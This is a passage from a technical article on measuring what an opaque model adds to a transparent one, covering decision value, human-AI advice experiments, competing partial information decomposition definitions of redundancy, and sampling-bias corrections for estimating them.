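- With nested errors, the probability never exceeds 90% even when both signals are positive, so the gain is 0.
- With independent errors, both signals are positive in 37% of cases, made up of 36% where they are right and 1% where they are wrong. Acting in those cases earns 0.36 − 9 × 0.01 = 0.27.
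- If the signals are never both wrong, both are positive in 35% of cases and always right, which earns 0.35.

A person who knew Y in advance would earn 0.50. The next table repeats the calculation for milder penalties. Acting is worthwhile above a probability of 50% when the penalty is 1, and above 80% when it is 4.

| Penalty for acting when Y = 0 | Gain from replacing T with O | Gain from adding O, nested errors | Gain from adding O, independent errors | Gain from adding O, never both wrong |
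|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

O has the same unique information throughout the table, but the gain from replacing T with O can be 0.25 or zero. When the penalty is 1, the error pattern doesn't affect the gain, just as it didn't affect accuracy. When the penalty is 9, the entire gain comes from synergy. Even with the two 80% models, neither of which has unique information, a decision-maker would gain 0.32 − 9 × 0.02 = 0.14 by using both and nothing by using only one. The bound on losses is also too loose to help. With a penalty of 9, it limits the loss from using T instead of O to about 2.7, more than five times the gain from knowing Y perfectly.

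So if Uni(O) is zero, replacing T with O cannot help in any decision. A positive value means only that the replacement helps in some decision, which may not be the one the decision-maker faces.

A person who is unsure of the penalty can check every possible penalty. For a yes-or-no outcome, every decision problem breaks into simple choices like those in the table, each with its own threshold probability for acting. Guo and colleagues use this to test for the Blackwell order. If one signal does at least as well as another at every threshold between 0 and 1, it does at least as well in every decision.

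### Estimating the value from data

To estimate the complementary value, Guo and colleagues train two predictors of the outcome, one from both signals and one from T alone. For each case, their algorithm picks the best action according to each predictor and uses the true outcome to calculate how much more the decision-maker would have gained from the first action than from the second. It then averages these differences. They recommend testing the predictors on cases outside the training data. The method is simpler than finding the BROJA minimum from samples and also works when a signal is an image or a written report.

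The estimate depends on how good the predictors are. Guo and colleagues prove that if the predictor that uses both signals is well calibrated, so that events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, then no systematic change to its actions could raise the estimate by much. But this guarantee doesn't cover information that the predictor misses. If a predictor always gave the overall rate of disease, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the estimated value of every signal would be zero.

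Guo and colleagues demonstrate the method on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The outcome was heart dysfunction according to blood tests, O was one of five neural networks that read the X-ray, and radiologists' written reports took the place of T. They measured value with a quadratic score, 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). On 12,229 test images, the networks had similar AUCs, about 0.76 to 0.78. Each network added to the reports at least 20% of the value that an ideal decision-maker could gain from the reports and all five networks together. The reports also added value to every network.

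Guo and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.01, and at every one a vision transformer added more to the reports than the other four networks did. A hospital choosing one of the five to aid its radiologists could therefore pick the vision transformer without first deciding how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm. Avoiding that decision is the main attraction of the Blackwell order, which here compares what each network adds to the reports rather than the networks alone.

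The size of the added value is less certain. A rule-based program had reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so some of what the networks seemed to add may have been in the full text. The estimates also varied with the type of predictor. The value of the image data alone was 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with boosted decision trees. The neural network gave the lowest value even though it had the best quadratic score, the measure used as the payoff.

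### Do people obtain the gain?

The complementary value assumes an ideal user. To test whether it predicts what real people gain, Guo and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 421 Americans estimated house prices in Ames, Iowa. Each person guessed the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised the guesses after seeing an AI model's predictions. The researchers relabelled two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values so that people could make little use of them.

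About half of the participants got a model trained on all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The rest got a model trained only on the four readable features. The two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5% of the price, but the six-feature model could add more to what people already knew. Its complementary value was a 4.61-percentage-point reduction in error, compared with 2.00 for the four-feature model.

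Participants also saw either no explanation, a SHAP explanation, or a SHAP explanation with highlights. SHAP is a standard method that shows how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. The highlights marked the features through which the model added information that people's own guesses lacked. The table shows how many percentage points the average error fell between the first and second guesses.

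| Explanation | Six-feature model | Four-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All participants | 6.24 | 5.96 |

Guo and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the model with more complementary information helped people more. The overall difference was 0.28 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple tests). Without highlights, people did slightly better with the four-feature model, even though it had less complementary information. They did clearly better with the six-feature model only when highlights showed them where its extra information came from (p < 0.001). Highlights also made the six-feature model more useful than SHAP alone did (p = 0.002). The experiment is therefore better evidence for using highlights than for choosing a model by its complementary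 value.

An analysis of older data gives similar results. It covers 1,088 people who made yes-or-no judgments in four areas, before and after seeing an AI system's advice. The payoff is again a quadratic score.

| Task | Complementary value of the AI's advice | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

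People improved most on the task with the highest complementary value. However, they improved more on cities than on census questions, even though the advice had less complementary value for cities. On every task, the improvement was well under half of the complementary value.

People who see a model's predictions can fail to use much of the information in them. Guo and colleagues reanalysed judgments by 5,524 people about whether videos were genuine or fake. The AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the total available value, and people's own judgments about 15%. After people had seen the AI system's predictions, their revised judgments contained only about 30%. An ideal decision-maker would have done better using the AI system's predictions directly than using the revised judgments.

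### The marginal value of an AI signal

The framework of Amin and colleagues accounts for this gap. Their marginal value is the same quantity as complementary information value, with losses in place of payoffs. For squared error and the logarithmic penalty, among others, they prove that

actual gain = marginal value − cost of misuse.

The cost of misuse measures how far the person's decisions fall short of the best decisions possible with both signals. When it exceeds the marginal value, the AI system makes the person's decisions worse.

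Amin and colleagues study one kind of misuse, correlation neglect, in detail. It occurs when people treat the AI system's opinion as independent of their own, even though both rest partly on the same evidence. In their model, the doctor and the AI system each average a set of equally good clues about a patient. The overlap is the share of the AI system's clues that the doctor already has.

Suppose the doctor has 20 clues and the AI system has 5, 4 of which the doctor also has. The doctor's background knowledge is worth another 5 clues. On a scale where the average squared error with background knowledge alone is 1, the doctor's own clues reduce the error to 0.200. Using the AI system's opinion ideally would reduce it to 0.198, so the opinion's marginal value is positive but tiny. A doctor who treats the opinion as independent counts the four shared clues twice, and the error rises to 0.211.

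With little overlap, even people who neglect correlation benefit from the AI system. With moderate overlap, a weak system harms them and a strong one helps. With high overlap, the AI-assisted person is never the best choice. The person alone is the best choice while the system is weak, and the system alone is the best choice once it is strong enough.

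## Why do the definitions of redundancy disagree, and does the choice change the verdict?

In the running example, O has 0.253 bits of unique information under the BROJA definition. Other definitions satisfy the same three PID equations but give values from below zero to 0.531 bits. The definitions disagree because it isn't obvious what it means for two sources to provide "the same" information. It could mean the same amount about each outcome, the same help with decisions, or the same change in belief in each case.

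### The two-bit copy

Williams and Beer proposed their own definition of redundancy along with PID. It starts from the specific information that a source provides about one value of the outcome:

I(O;Y=y) = Σ p(o|y) log₂ [p(y|o) / p(y)],

where the sum runs over O's possible readings. This measures how much O raises the probability of y, on average, in cases where y is the true outcome. Redundancy is the smaller of the two sources' values, averaged over the outcomes:

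Red = Σ p(y) min{ I(O;Y=y), I(T;Y=y) }.

The idea is that if both sources provide at least a certain amount of information about an outcome, you can get that amount from either one. The definition works for any number of sources and never produces negative parts.

A simple example discredited this definition. Let O and T be independent fair bits, and let Y be a copy of both, so that Y has four equally likely values. Seeing either bit raises the probability of the true value from 1/4 to 1/2, which is 1 bit of specific information. The minimum is therefore 1 bit for every outcome, so redundancy under this definition is 1 bit. The PID equations then give 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. But O reveals only the first bit of Y and T reveals only the second, so the sources seem to share no information.

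Harder and colleagues concluded that Williams and Beer had measured whether the sources provide the same amount of information, rather than whether they provide the same information. They proposed the identity property, which says that if Y is a copy of the pair (O, T), the redundancy between O and T should equal I(O;T), the information they have about each other. This is zero for independent bits.

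Some researchers reject this requirement. Suppose we rename the four values of Y as A, B, C and D. O distinguishes A or B from C or D, and T distinguishes A or C from B or D. If the true value is A, both sources rule out D, so they have something in common. Nothing in the probabilities shows that Y really consists of two separate bits. Most later definitions can be understood as responses to this example. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, conclude that the identity property suits some conceptions of redundancy and not others.

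### Minimum mutual information and imitation

Barrett's minimum mutual information is the simplest definition:

Red = min{ I(Y;O), I(Y;T) }.

Barrett introduced minimum mutual information for Gaussian variables, and it became popular because it is easy to compute. It also gives 1 bit of redundancy for the two-bit copy. Its main drawback is that the weaker source can never have unique information, whatever that source measures. In Williams and Beer's example with three outcomes, where each source identifies a different value, it treats all 0.918 bits from each source as redundant. Williams and Beer's definition gives each source 0.333 unique bits, and BROJA gives each 0.667.

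The choice of definition can determine a study's result in advance. Van Santen and colleagues discuss a preprint that measured how much information each symptom in a network provides about another symptom, compared with a summary of all the rest. The preprint used minimum mutual information as its main definition and found almost no unique information for any symptom. The formula guarantees this result whenever the summary is more informative than the single symptom. Likewise, an analyst who uses it to compare a strong opaque model with a weaker transparent one will always find that the transparent model has no unique information.

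BROJA uses the arrangement of errors in which O adds least to T. It passes the two-bit copy test, because there the pairs (Y,O) and (Y,T) determine the whole distribution, so nothing can be rearranged and each source has 1 unique bit. Liardi and colleagues report the criticism that BROJA's rearranging of errors introduces artificial correlation between the sources and so overestimates redundancy. This happens in the running example, where BROJA calculates Uni(O) for independent errors as if they were nested. BROJA also gives a full decomposition only for two sources.

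Kolchinsky extended the idea of imitation to any number of sources:

Red = max I(Q;Y),

where the maximum runs over every signal Q that someone could imitate from O alone and also from T alone. In the running example, T is such a signal, since adding noise to O produces an imitation of it, and redundancy is again 0.278 bits. For the two-bit copy it is zero.

However, the PID equations can then produce negative parts. Kolchinsky avoids this by dropping the requirement that the parts sum to the total. He calculates synergy from a separate quantity, union information, which is the least information about Y in any signal from which someone could imitate both O and T. Matthias and colleagues object that the result is no longer a decomposition of mutual information, because parts that don't add up to the whole can't all mean what their names suggest. The dispute makes no difference in the running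 example, where the union information is O's 0.531 bits, which leaves 0.105 bits of synergy, as the PID equations require.

### Information in a common variable

Griffith and colleagues also maximise I(Q;Y), but more strictly, using only variables Q that can be calculated without error from O alone and from T alone. Two sources then share information only if they contain exactly the same variable. This gives zero redundancy for the two-bit copy, as Harder and colleagues wanted.

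The definition fails when the sources are noisy. In the running example, O sometimes reports heads when T reports tails, and vice versa, so only a constant can be calculated without error both from O alone and from T alone. Redundancy is therefore zero, and all of each model's information counts as unique, 0.531 bits for O and 0.278 bits for T. These add up to 0.809 bits, but the models together provide only 0.636 bits, so synergy has to be −0.173 bits.

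Redundancy under this definition can also change abruptly. Two identical models that are right in 90% of cases share 0.531 bits. If they disagreed in one case in a million, in both directions, their redundancy would fall to zero. Two real predictors almost always disagree somewhere, so the definition is of little use for comparing them.

### Measuring redundancy case by case

Pointwise definitions start from individual cases. The pointwise information of a reading o about the true outcome y is

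i(o;y) = log₂ [p(y|o) / p(y)].

Pointwise mutual information is positive if a reading makes the true outcome more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. Its average is the mutual information, which can't be negative, but pointwise definitions of redundancy allow the separate parts of that information to have negative averages.

Ince's version, common change in surprisal, calculates the overlap i(o;y) + i(t;y) − i(o,t;y), or co-information, for each case. The overlap counts as redundancy only if it has the same sign as i(o;y), i(t;y) and i(o,t;y). Ince's method uses the maximum-entropy distribution with the same pairwise distributions as the original, which is the actual distribution in the running example with independent errors.

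| Case | Share of cases | i(o;y) | i(t;y) | i(o,t;y) | Overlap | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.72 | 0.848 | 0.678 | 0.960 | 0.566 | yes |
| Only O right | 0.18 | 0.848 | −1.322 | 0.469 | −0.943 | no |
| Only T right | 0.08 | −2.322 | 0.678 | −0.700 | −0.943 | no |
| Both wrong | 0.02 | −2.322 | −1.322 | −4.209 | 0.566 | no |

Only cases where both models are right contribute, so redundancy is 0.72 × 0.566 = 0.407 bits. T provides 0.278 bits in total, so Uni(T) is 0.278 − 0.407 = −0.129 bits. T's errors reduce its total information but not its redundancy, so the whole reduction comes out of its unique information.

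Makkeh and colleagues' definition, shared exclusions, is based on what two observers both know. Suppose one sees O = o and the other sees T = t. Each can be sure that "O = o or T = t" is true, because it follows from either observation. Redundancy is the average information that this shared statement provides about the true outcome:

Red = Σ p(o,t,y) log₂ [p(y | O = o or T = t) / p(y)].

In the two-bit copy, the statement rules out one value of Y and raises the probability of the true value from 1/4 to 1/3, so redundancy is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. In an exclusive-or, where neither source alone provides any information, redundancy is negative. If both bits are 0, the shared statement is that at least one of them is 0. This leaves three equally likely combinations, only one of which gives the true value of Y. The probability of that value therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and redundancy is log₂(2/3)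 = −0.585 bits.

In the running example, the redundancy is 0.443 bits, which leaves 0.088 bits of unique information for O and −0.165 bits for T. The negative value comes mainly from the 18% of cases where only T is wrong. For example, the coin may land heads while O reports heads and T reports tails. The shared statement is then "O reports heads or T reports tails", which makes heads 53% likely. T's report alone makes heads only 20% likely, so T's unique information is negative in this case.

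Matthias and colleagues think that negative parts can be acceptable if they have a clear interpretation, such as misinformation, but that anyone who proposes such a measure has to provide that interpretation. Shared exclusions has one, but someone comparing two models wants to know how much information T has and O lacks, and that amount can't be −0.165 bits.

Finn and Lizier's definition gives an even stranger result. It uses surprisal, h(o) = −log₂ p(o), which is large for rare readings:

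Red = Σ p(o,t,y) [ min{h(o), h(t)} − min{h(o|y), h(t|y)} ].

In the running example, each model outputs heads half the time, so h(o) and h(t) are always 1 bit. The second minimum averages 0.209 bits because it is large only if both models are wrong. Redundancy is therefore 0.791 bits, more than the two models provide together, and O has −0.260 bits of unique information even though O is the better model.

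### Dependency constraints

James and colleagues measure unique information by building up a system's relationships step by step. For two sources, the method only has to compare two distributions. The first is the most random distribution that keeps the pairs (Y,O) and (Y,T) as they are in the data. The second is the most random distribution that also keeps (O,T). Uni(O) is the smaller value of I(Y;O|T) in these two distributions.

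If the errors are independent, both reference distributions are identical to the actual one, so O's unique information equals its conditional information, 0.358 bits, and there is no synergy. The method never gives negative parts for two sources, and it gives zero redundancy for the two-bit copy. But like BROJA, it gives a full decomposition only for two sources.

It also breaks the link between unique information and the Blackwell order. The two 80% models with independent errors have no unique information under BROJA, but each has 0.182 bits under dependency constraints. A hospital's conclusion about whether its opaque model had any information that its transparent one lacked would therefore depend on the definition.

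### The verdicts on the running example

The next table gives all the results for independent errors, in bits, with the redundancy of the two-bit copy for comparison.

| Definition | Redundancy in the two-bit copy | Redundant | Unique to O | Unique to T | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 1 | 0.278 | 0.253 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Minimum mutual information | 1 | 0.278 | 0.253 | 0 | 0.105 |
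| BROJA | 0 | 0.278 | 0.253 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Kolchinsky | 0 | 0.278 | 0.253 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Dependency constraints | 0 | 0.173 | 0.358 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Common variable | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.278 | −0.173 |
| Common change in surprisal | 0 | 0.407 | 0.124 | −0.129 | 0.234 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.443 | 0.088 | −0.165 | 0.270 |
| Finn and Lizier | 1 | 0.791 | −0.260 | −0.513 | 0.618 |

Four definitions agree on 0.253 bits, but only because the example is simple. Heads and tails are equally likely, each model is equally accurate for both, and O can imitate T. Williams and Beer's minimum is therefore the same for both outcomes, and T is the most informative signal that both models can imitate. The definitions disagree in the two-bit copy and in the example with three outcomes.

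As long as no part is negative, every definition gives O at least 0.253 bits of unique information. T has no unique information under BROJA but 0.105 bits under dependency constraints, so the choice of definition matters most for someone deciding whether to stop using T.

### Two extremes and the measures between them

Van Santen and colleagues give a simple explanation for these differences. For two sources, every decomposition without negative parts has the form

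Red = max(0, C) + δ

Syn = max(0, −C) + δ,

where C is the co-information and δ is an amount they call the overlap. Raising δ by one bit takes a bit of unique information from each source and adds one bit to redundancy and one to synergy. The data determine C and the largest possible δ, and the definition determines where δ lies between zero and that maximum.

Hi-Fi, originally a method for measuring how important a feature is to a prediction, gives zero overlap. Minimum mutual information always gives the largest overlap. Van Santen and colleagues proved that dependency constraints and BROJA lie between them, in that order, for every distribution of two sources and an outcome. With independent errors, the overlap can be anything from 0 bits, the value dependency constraints gives, to 0.105 bits, the value BROJA gives.

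BROJA gives the largest unique information among definitions that have no negative parts and use only the pairs (Y,O) and (Y,T). An earlier section left out the second condition. Definitions that also use the relation between O and T can give more, as the following values of Uni(O) show.

| Definition | Nested errors | Independent errors | Never both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0.253 | 0.358 | 0.446 |
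| Dependency constraints | 0.253 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Williams and Beer, minimum mutual information, BROJA, Kolchinsky | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Common variable | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Common change in surprisal | 0.113 | 0.124 | 0.163 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.097 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| Finn and Lizier | −0.125 | −0.260 | −0.300 |

When the models' errors are nested, T adds nothing to O, so the largest possible overlap is zero and every definition without negative parts gives the same answer. The definitions diverge as the models fail on different cases more often, which is also when an opaque model is most useful as an addition to a transparent one.

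Minimum mutual information is the only possible choice for someone who wants redundancy to depend on nothing except the two numbers I(Y;O) and I(Y;T). Van Santen and colleagues prove this by constructing a second system with the same two numbers. In the running example, the proof works as follows:

1. Replace T with a copy of O that is blank in 47.6% of cases, chosen at random. This copy provides 0.524 × 0.531 = 0.278 bits about Y, exactly as much as T did.
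2. The copy adds nothing to O, so the co-information of the new system is also 0.278 bits. Redundancy must be at least this large, or synergy would be negative.
3. Redundancy can't exceed 0.278 bits, or the copy's unique information would be negative. It is therefore exactly 0.278 bits.
4. The original system has the same two numbers, so its redundancy must be the same.

Very different systems can look alike to a measure that uses only two numbers. Van Santen and colleagues use two distributions that James and Crutchfield constructed. In one, each pair of variables shares its own private bit, so each source has one unique bit. In the other, all three variables share a bit, and a second bit of the outcome is the exclusive-or of one bit from each source. In both systems, each source provides 1 bit about the outcome, and the two together provide 2. Minimum mutual information gives one redundant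 bit and one synergistic bit for both systems, and Hi-Fi gives zero for both quantities in each system. BROJA and dependency constraints distinguish the two systems.

On 800 random distributions, BROJA was typically at the maximum overlap when the variables had two values and 63% of the way to it when they had three. The dependency-constraints definition was typically only 13% to 23% of the way. The pointwise definitions gave at least one negative part in 26% to 97% of distributions, depending on the definition and the type of distribution. Large differences like those in the running example are therefore not unusual.

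High overlap can also exaggerate synergy. Van Santen and colleagues simulated yes-or-no outcomes whose log-odds were a simple sum of the effects of two inputs. Minimum mutual information gave positive synergy in 86% of these systems. In 46% of them, it did so even though the co-information showed no net synergy. Synergy under this definition is therefore not evidence that two models' signals interact.

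### Why no definition has every desirable property

Researchers have tried to settle the disagreement by listing properties a good definition should have. Liardi and colleagues checked 19 definitions against about twenty of these properties. BROJA had the most, 16, and common change in surprisal had the fewest, 5. This table lists some of the properties that matter for comparing models.

| Definition | No negative parts for two sources | Zero unique information exactly when imitation is possible | Chain rule for outcomes | Changes smoothly with the data | Works for more than two sources |
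|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Minimum mutual information | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| BROJA | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Kolchinsky | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Dependency constraints | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Common variable | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Common change in surprisal | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Shared exclusions | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
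| Finn and Lizier | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The chain rule applies to outcomes with several components, such as a diagnosis and its severity. It requires the redundancy about both to equal the redundancy about the diagnosis plus the redundancy about the severity once the diagnosis is known. Mutual information satisfies a chain rule, so it seems reasonable to expect redundancy to as well.

Matthias and colleagues proved that no definition of redundancy can at once satisfy the chain rule, avoid negative parts and give the same result when someone relabels a variable's values. Liardi and colleagues independently found a closely related result. The proof needs only two independent fair bits, O and T. Let X be their exclusive-or, and let the outcome be the pair (O, X).

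1. Start with the component O. T reveals nothing about O, so the two sources have no redundancy about it.
2. Once O is known, the source O has nothing more to reveal about X. Redundancy is again zero, and the total is 0 bits.
3. Now start with X instead. Neither source alone reveals anything about X, so redundancy is zero.
4. Once X is known, either source is enough to determine O. Both therefore provide the same full bit, and the total is 1 bit.

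Listing the components in a different order has changed the redundancy from 0 to 1 bit. The proof assumes only that a source that reveals nothing about an outcome shares no information about it, and that two sources that each determine an outcome share all the information about it. Shared exclusions keeps the chain rule by dropping the first assumption, so it can assign −0.585 bits of redundancy to two sources that each carry no information about the outcome. BROJA drops the chain rule instead. This doesn't matter for a single yes-or-no outcome, but an analyst who splits a diagnosis into components can't add up their redundancies to get the total.

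Another conflict arises with three or more sources, where no definition can avoid negative parts, give zero redundancy for the two-bit copy and ignore relabelling all at once. Rauh and colleagues discovered this conflict, and Matthias and colleagues showed that it needs fewer assumptions. Suppose two sources are independent fair bits, a third is their exclusive-or, and the outcome consists of all three. Each source provides 1 bit, but the outcome has only 2 bits, so without negative parts, at least two sources must share something. But any two sources determine the outcome, so for those two it is a relabelled two-bit copy, and they should share nothing.

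BROJA avoids this conflict when there are two sources. The conflict therefore doesn't arise when an analyst compares one opaque model with one transparent model, but it would if the analyst added a second transparent model as a separate source.

In *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) prove that with four or more sources, no decomposition of the kind Williams and Beer proposed can be consistent for every subset of the sources. They attribute this to the assumption that the whole always equals the sum of its parts, and propose separate measures of unique and synergistic information instead.

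Lyu and colleagues also offer an explicit formula for two sources that they say satisfies every property on their list. It defines redundancy as the information that O and T would have about each other if their errors were independent. In the running example with independent errors, the formula gives the same values as dependency constraints. But Liardi and colleagues point out that it assigns unique information to each of two identical sources. If both models are copies of the same 90% predictor, each gets 0.211 unique bits, and the synergy is −0.211. A measure of what one model knows and another doesn't should give each copy zero unique bits.

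### Should the question decide the definition?

Liardi and colleagues recommend choosing a definition to suit the application. The parts shouldn't be negative if they are supposed to be amounts of information that someone can send or use, but negative values can make sense if the parts are average changes in belief. When data are noisy or scarce, small changes in the data shouldn't cause large changes in the result.

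Others might conclude that a method with so many incompatible versions doesn't measure anything definite. Matthias and colleagues call abandoning PID "an understandable position" but consider it premature, partly because PID is already useful in practice. In "infomorphic" neural networks, for example, artificial neurons learn by adjusting redundancy and other parts of the decomposition. This shows that the quantities make good training signals but, as Matthias and colleagues acknowledge, not that they measure what their names suggest.

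The advice to start from the question works fairly well for comparing two models. Whether O could replace T depends only on each model's own relation to the outcome, so that question favours BROJA. Finding out whether the models are right about different patients requires a definition that uses their joint errors, such as dependency constraints.

However, if a question is precise enough to select a definition of redundancy, it can often be answered without one. The gains from replacing T with O and from adding O to T don't depend on the definition, and neither does the payoff in a known decision. PID is most useful for asking how much of the gain from adding O would also be available from O alone, and the definitions disagree on the answer.

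The disagreement undermines any claim that a certain percentage of the information is unique to an opaque model, unless it specifies the definition of redundancy. With independent errors, O's unique share of the 0.636 bits is 40% under BROJA, 56% under dependency constraints and 14% under shared exclusions. An analyst who chose a definition after seeing these figures could pick the one that best supported a preferred conclusion.

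It is safer to choose the definition in advance and also report the lowest and highest values that Uni(O) can take without making any part of the decomposition negative. For the two 80% models, these limits are 0 and 0.182 bits, so the data alone don't determine whether the opaque model has any unique information.

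## How reliably can these quantities be estimated from data?

The running example gives an exact probability for every combination of Y, O and T, but someone comparing two real models must estimate these probabilities from a sample of cases. The estimation errors systematically make signals look more informative than they are, and they inflate synergy far more than redundancy.

### Why small samples create false information

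Suppose O is noise, unrelated to a fair coin Y, and an analyst sorts 1,000 readings of O into ten bins of 100. Each bin should have about 50 heads, but chance typically moves that number by about 5. A signal that raised the probability of heads to 55% would provide 0.007 bits, so the analyst will calculate roughly that amount for a bin with 55 heads. A bin with 45 heads gives the same false 0.007 bits, because the calculation counts a departure from 50% in either direction as information. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) shows the results of 5,000 simulations in which the true information is zero but the average estimate is positive.

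Statisticians call an estimate that puts observed frequencies straight into the formula a plug-in estimate. Treves and Panzeri (1995), in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, worked out its average error as a series in 1/N, where N is the number of cases. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, calculated the leading terms for several measures. If Y has S possible values, O has R bins and every combination can occur, the leading term for mutual information is

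bias of I(Y;O) ≈ (S − 1)(R − 1) / (2N ln 2).

With two outcomes, ten bins and 1,000 cases, this is 9/1,386 = 0.0065 bits. The bias of conditional information is ten times larger if T also has ten bins. The analyst then has to measure O's information separately within each of T's bins, and each of those holds only 100 cases:

bias of I(Y;O|T) ≈ 9 / (2 × 100 × ln 2) = 0.065 bits.

A useless opaque model would therefore appear to add 0.065 bits to the transparent one, about a quarter of the 0.253 bits by which O really exceeds T in the running example.

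The formula assumes that every combination of bins and outcomes gets a reasonable number of cases, so it fails for rare outcomes. A sample of 1,000 of the Swedish ECGs would include about six sudden deaths for 100 combinations of bins. The formula would still predict 0.065 false bits, which is more than the entropy of sudden death, about 0.053 bits.

### Where the false information ends up

*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) examines how the bias divides among the parts of a PID. For binned data, the bias of synergy grows in proportion to S × R²/N, and the bias of redundancy grows no faster than S × R/N. The bias of unique information mostly falls between the two.

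Synergy is harder to estimate than the other parts because it depends on more probabilities. Under BROJA, the other parts depend only on the pairs (Y,O) and (Y,T). With two outcomes and ten bins per model, each pair has a table of 20 probabilities. Synergy also depends on the full table of Y, O and T, which has 200 probabilities, so each is estimated from far fewer cases.

If both models are pure noise, the leading bias term for the joint information I(Y;O,T) is 99/1,386 = 0.071 bits. The parts other than synergy total at most 0.013 bits, the sum of the false information measured for each model separately, so at least 0.058 of the 0.071 false bits, more than four fifths, must appear as synergy. This distorts the choice between replacing T with O and adding O to T. The estimated gain from replacing T is nearly unbiased on average, because the 0.0065 false bits in each model cancel when one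 is subtracted from the other, but the estimated gain from adding O is too high by 0.065 bits.

Lorenz and colleagues also measured the effect in recordings of pairs of neurons. The target was something in the animal's environment, such as a sound or the animal's position on a track. The last column of the table shows the false synergy in the plug-in estimate as a percentage of the corrected value.

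| Recording | Pairs of neurons | Average number of cases | False synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse auditory cortex | 6,209 | 140 | about 60% |
| Mouse hippocampus | 36,158 | 870 | about 200% |
| Monkey auditory cortex | 83 | 43,092 | about 800% |

The monkey recording had by far the most cases, but its target could be any of 399 sounds, so each sound had only about 108 cases. In both recordings from auditory cortex, synergy was higher than redundancy in the plug-in estimates, but the order was reversed in the corrected estimates.

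These results cover BROJA, minimum mutual information and Williams and Beer's definition. Lorenz and colleagues expect other definitions to behave similarly if their redundancy depends only on the two pairs. The dependency-constraints definition also uses the relation between O and T, so its estimates of unique information could be more biased than BROJA's.

### Correcting the bias

Neuroscientists already had good corrections for sampling bias in estimates of ordinary mutual information. *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures* (Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues, 2007) combined methods to get unbiased estimates even when the number of trials per stimulus was as small as the number of possible responses. Lorenz and colleagues adapted two approaches to PID.

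In quadratic extrapolation, the analyst repeats the analysis on random halves and quarters of the data. The estimates fall as the sample size N grows, so the analyst fits a curve in 1/N and extrapolates to an infinite sample. In shuffle subtraction, the analyst randomly reassigns the outcomes to cases, which destroys all real information. Any information still measured is spurious, so the analyst averages it over 20 shuffles and subtracts that average from the original estimate.

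Extrapolation tends to leave synergy estimates slightly too high. Shuffling tends to make them too low, because the bias is larger when a signal has little information, and shuffled signals have none. Since these errors are mostly in opposite directions, Lorenz and colleagues recommend a weighted combination of the two methods, with weights tuned on simulated data.

Their rule of thumb is that corrected estimates are accurate if N > 4 × S × R², where N is the number of cases, S the number of outcomes, and R the number of bins per model. With two outcomes and ten bins per model, this requires more than 800 cases. The two-valued signals of the running example require more than 32. The rule doesn't apply to uncorrected estimates. In simulations with 512 cases and equal numbers of bins for the target and both sources, corrected estimates were accurate with up to six bins, while uncorrected estimates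 were accurate only with two.

### Optimisation on binned data

Even with perfect probabilities, an analyst who chooses BROJA still has to find the arrangement of errors in which O adds least to T. In the running example, it was enough to vary one number. Ten bins per model leave many more possibilities. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, solve this problem as follows:

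1. Sort the readings of each source into bins, and count how often each bin occurs with each outcome.
2. Consider every three-way table of Y, O and T that agrees with those two sets of counts.
3. Find the table that leaves the most uncertainty about Y for someone who has both sources.
4. Calculate the unique and redundant information from this table, and the synergy by comparing it with the real data.

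The third step is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it without getting stuck in a false optimum. Liang and colleagues report that the method works for up to about 100 values per variable. They use "exact" to describe only the optimisation. The method takes the binned frequencies as given, so the result still contains sampling bias and any error from the binning.

### A neural estimator

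Liang and colleagues built a second estimator for sources with too many dimensions to bin, such as images. It trains one classifier to predict Y from O and another to predict Y from T. Two more networks then take a batch of cases and produce a table with a weight for every combination of an O reading, a T reading and an outcome. Sinkhorn's algorithm, a standard procedure, repeatedly rescales the table's rows and columns until it agrees with the two classifiers. Training adjusts the networks to seek the table that maximises redundancy. The outcome must have a limited number of values, but the sources can be continuous.

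Both estimators gave the correct answers for simple logical functions of two bits, including exclusive-or. For harder tests, Liang and colleagues transformed hidden vectors of 50 numbers into high-dimensional sources. They generated the outcome from chosen vectors, so they knew where the information was. The table shows the results of three of these tests, in bits.

| Correct answer | Binned estimate | Neural estimate |
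|---|---|---|
| 0.58 redundant | 0.16 redundant, 0.05 synergistic | 0.29 redundant, 0.04 unique |
| 0.56 unique to one source | 0.16 unique, 0.05 synergistic | 0.30 unique |
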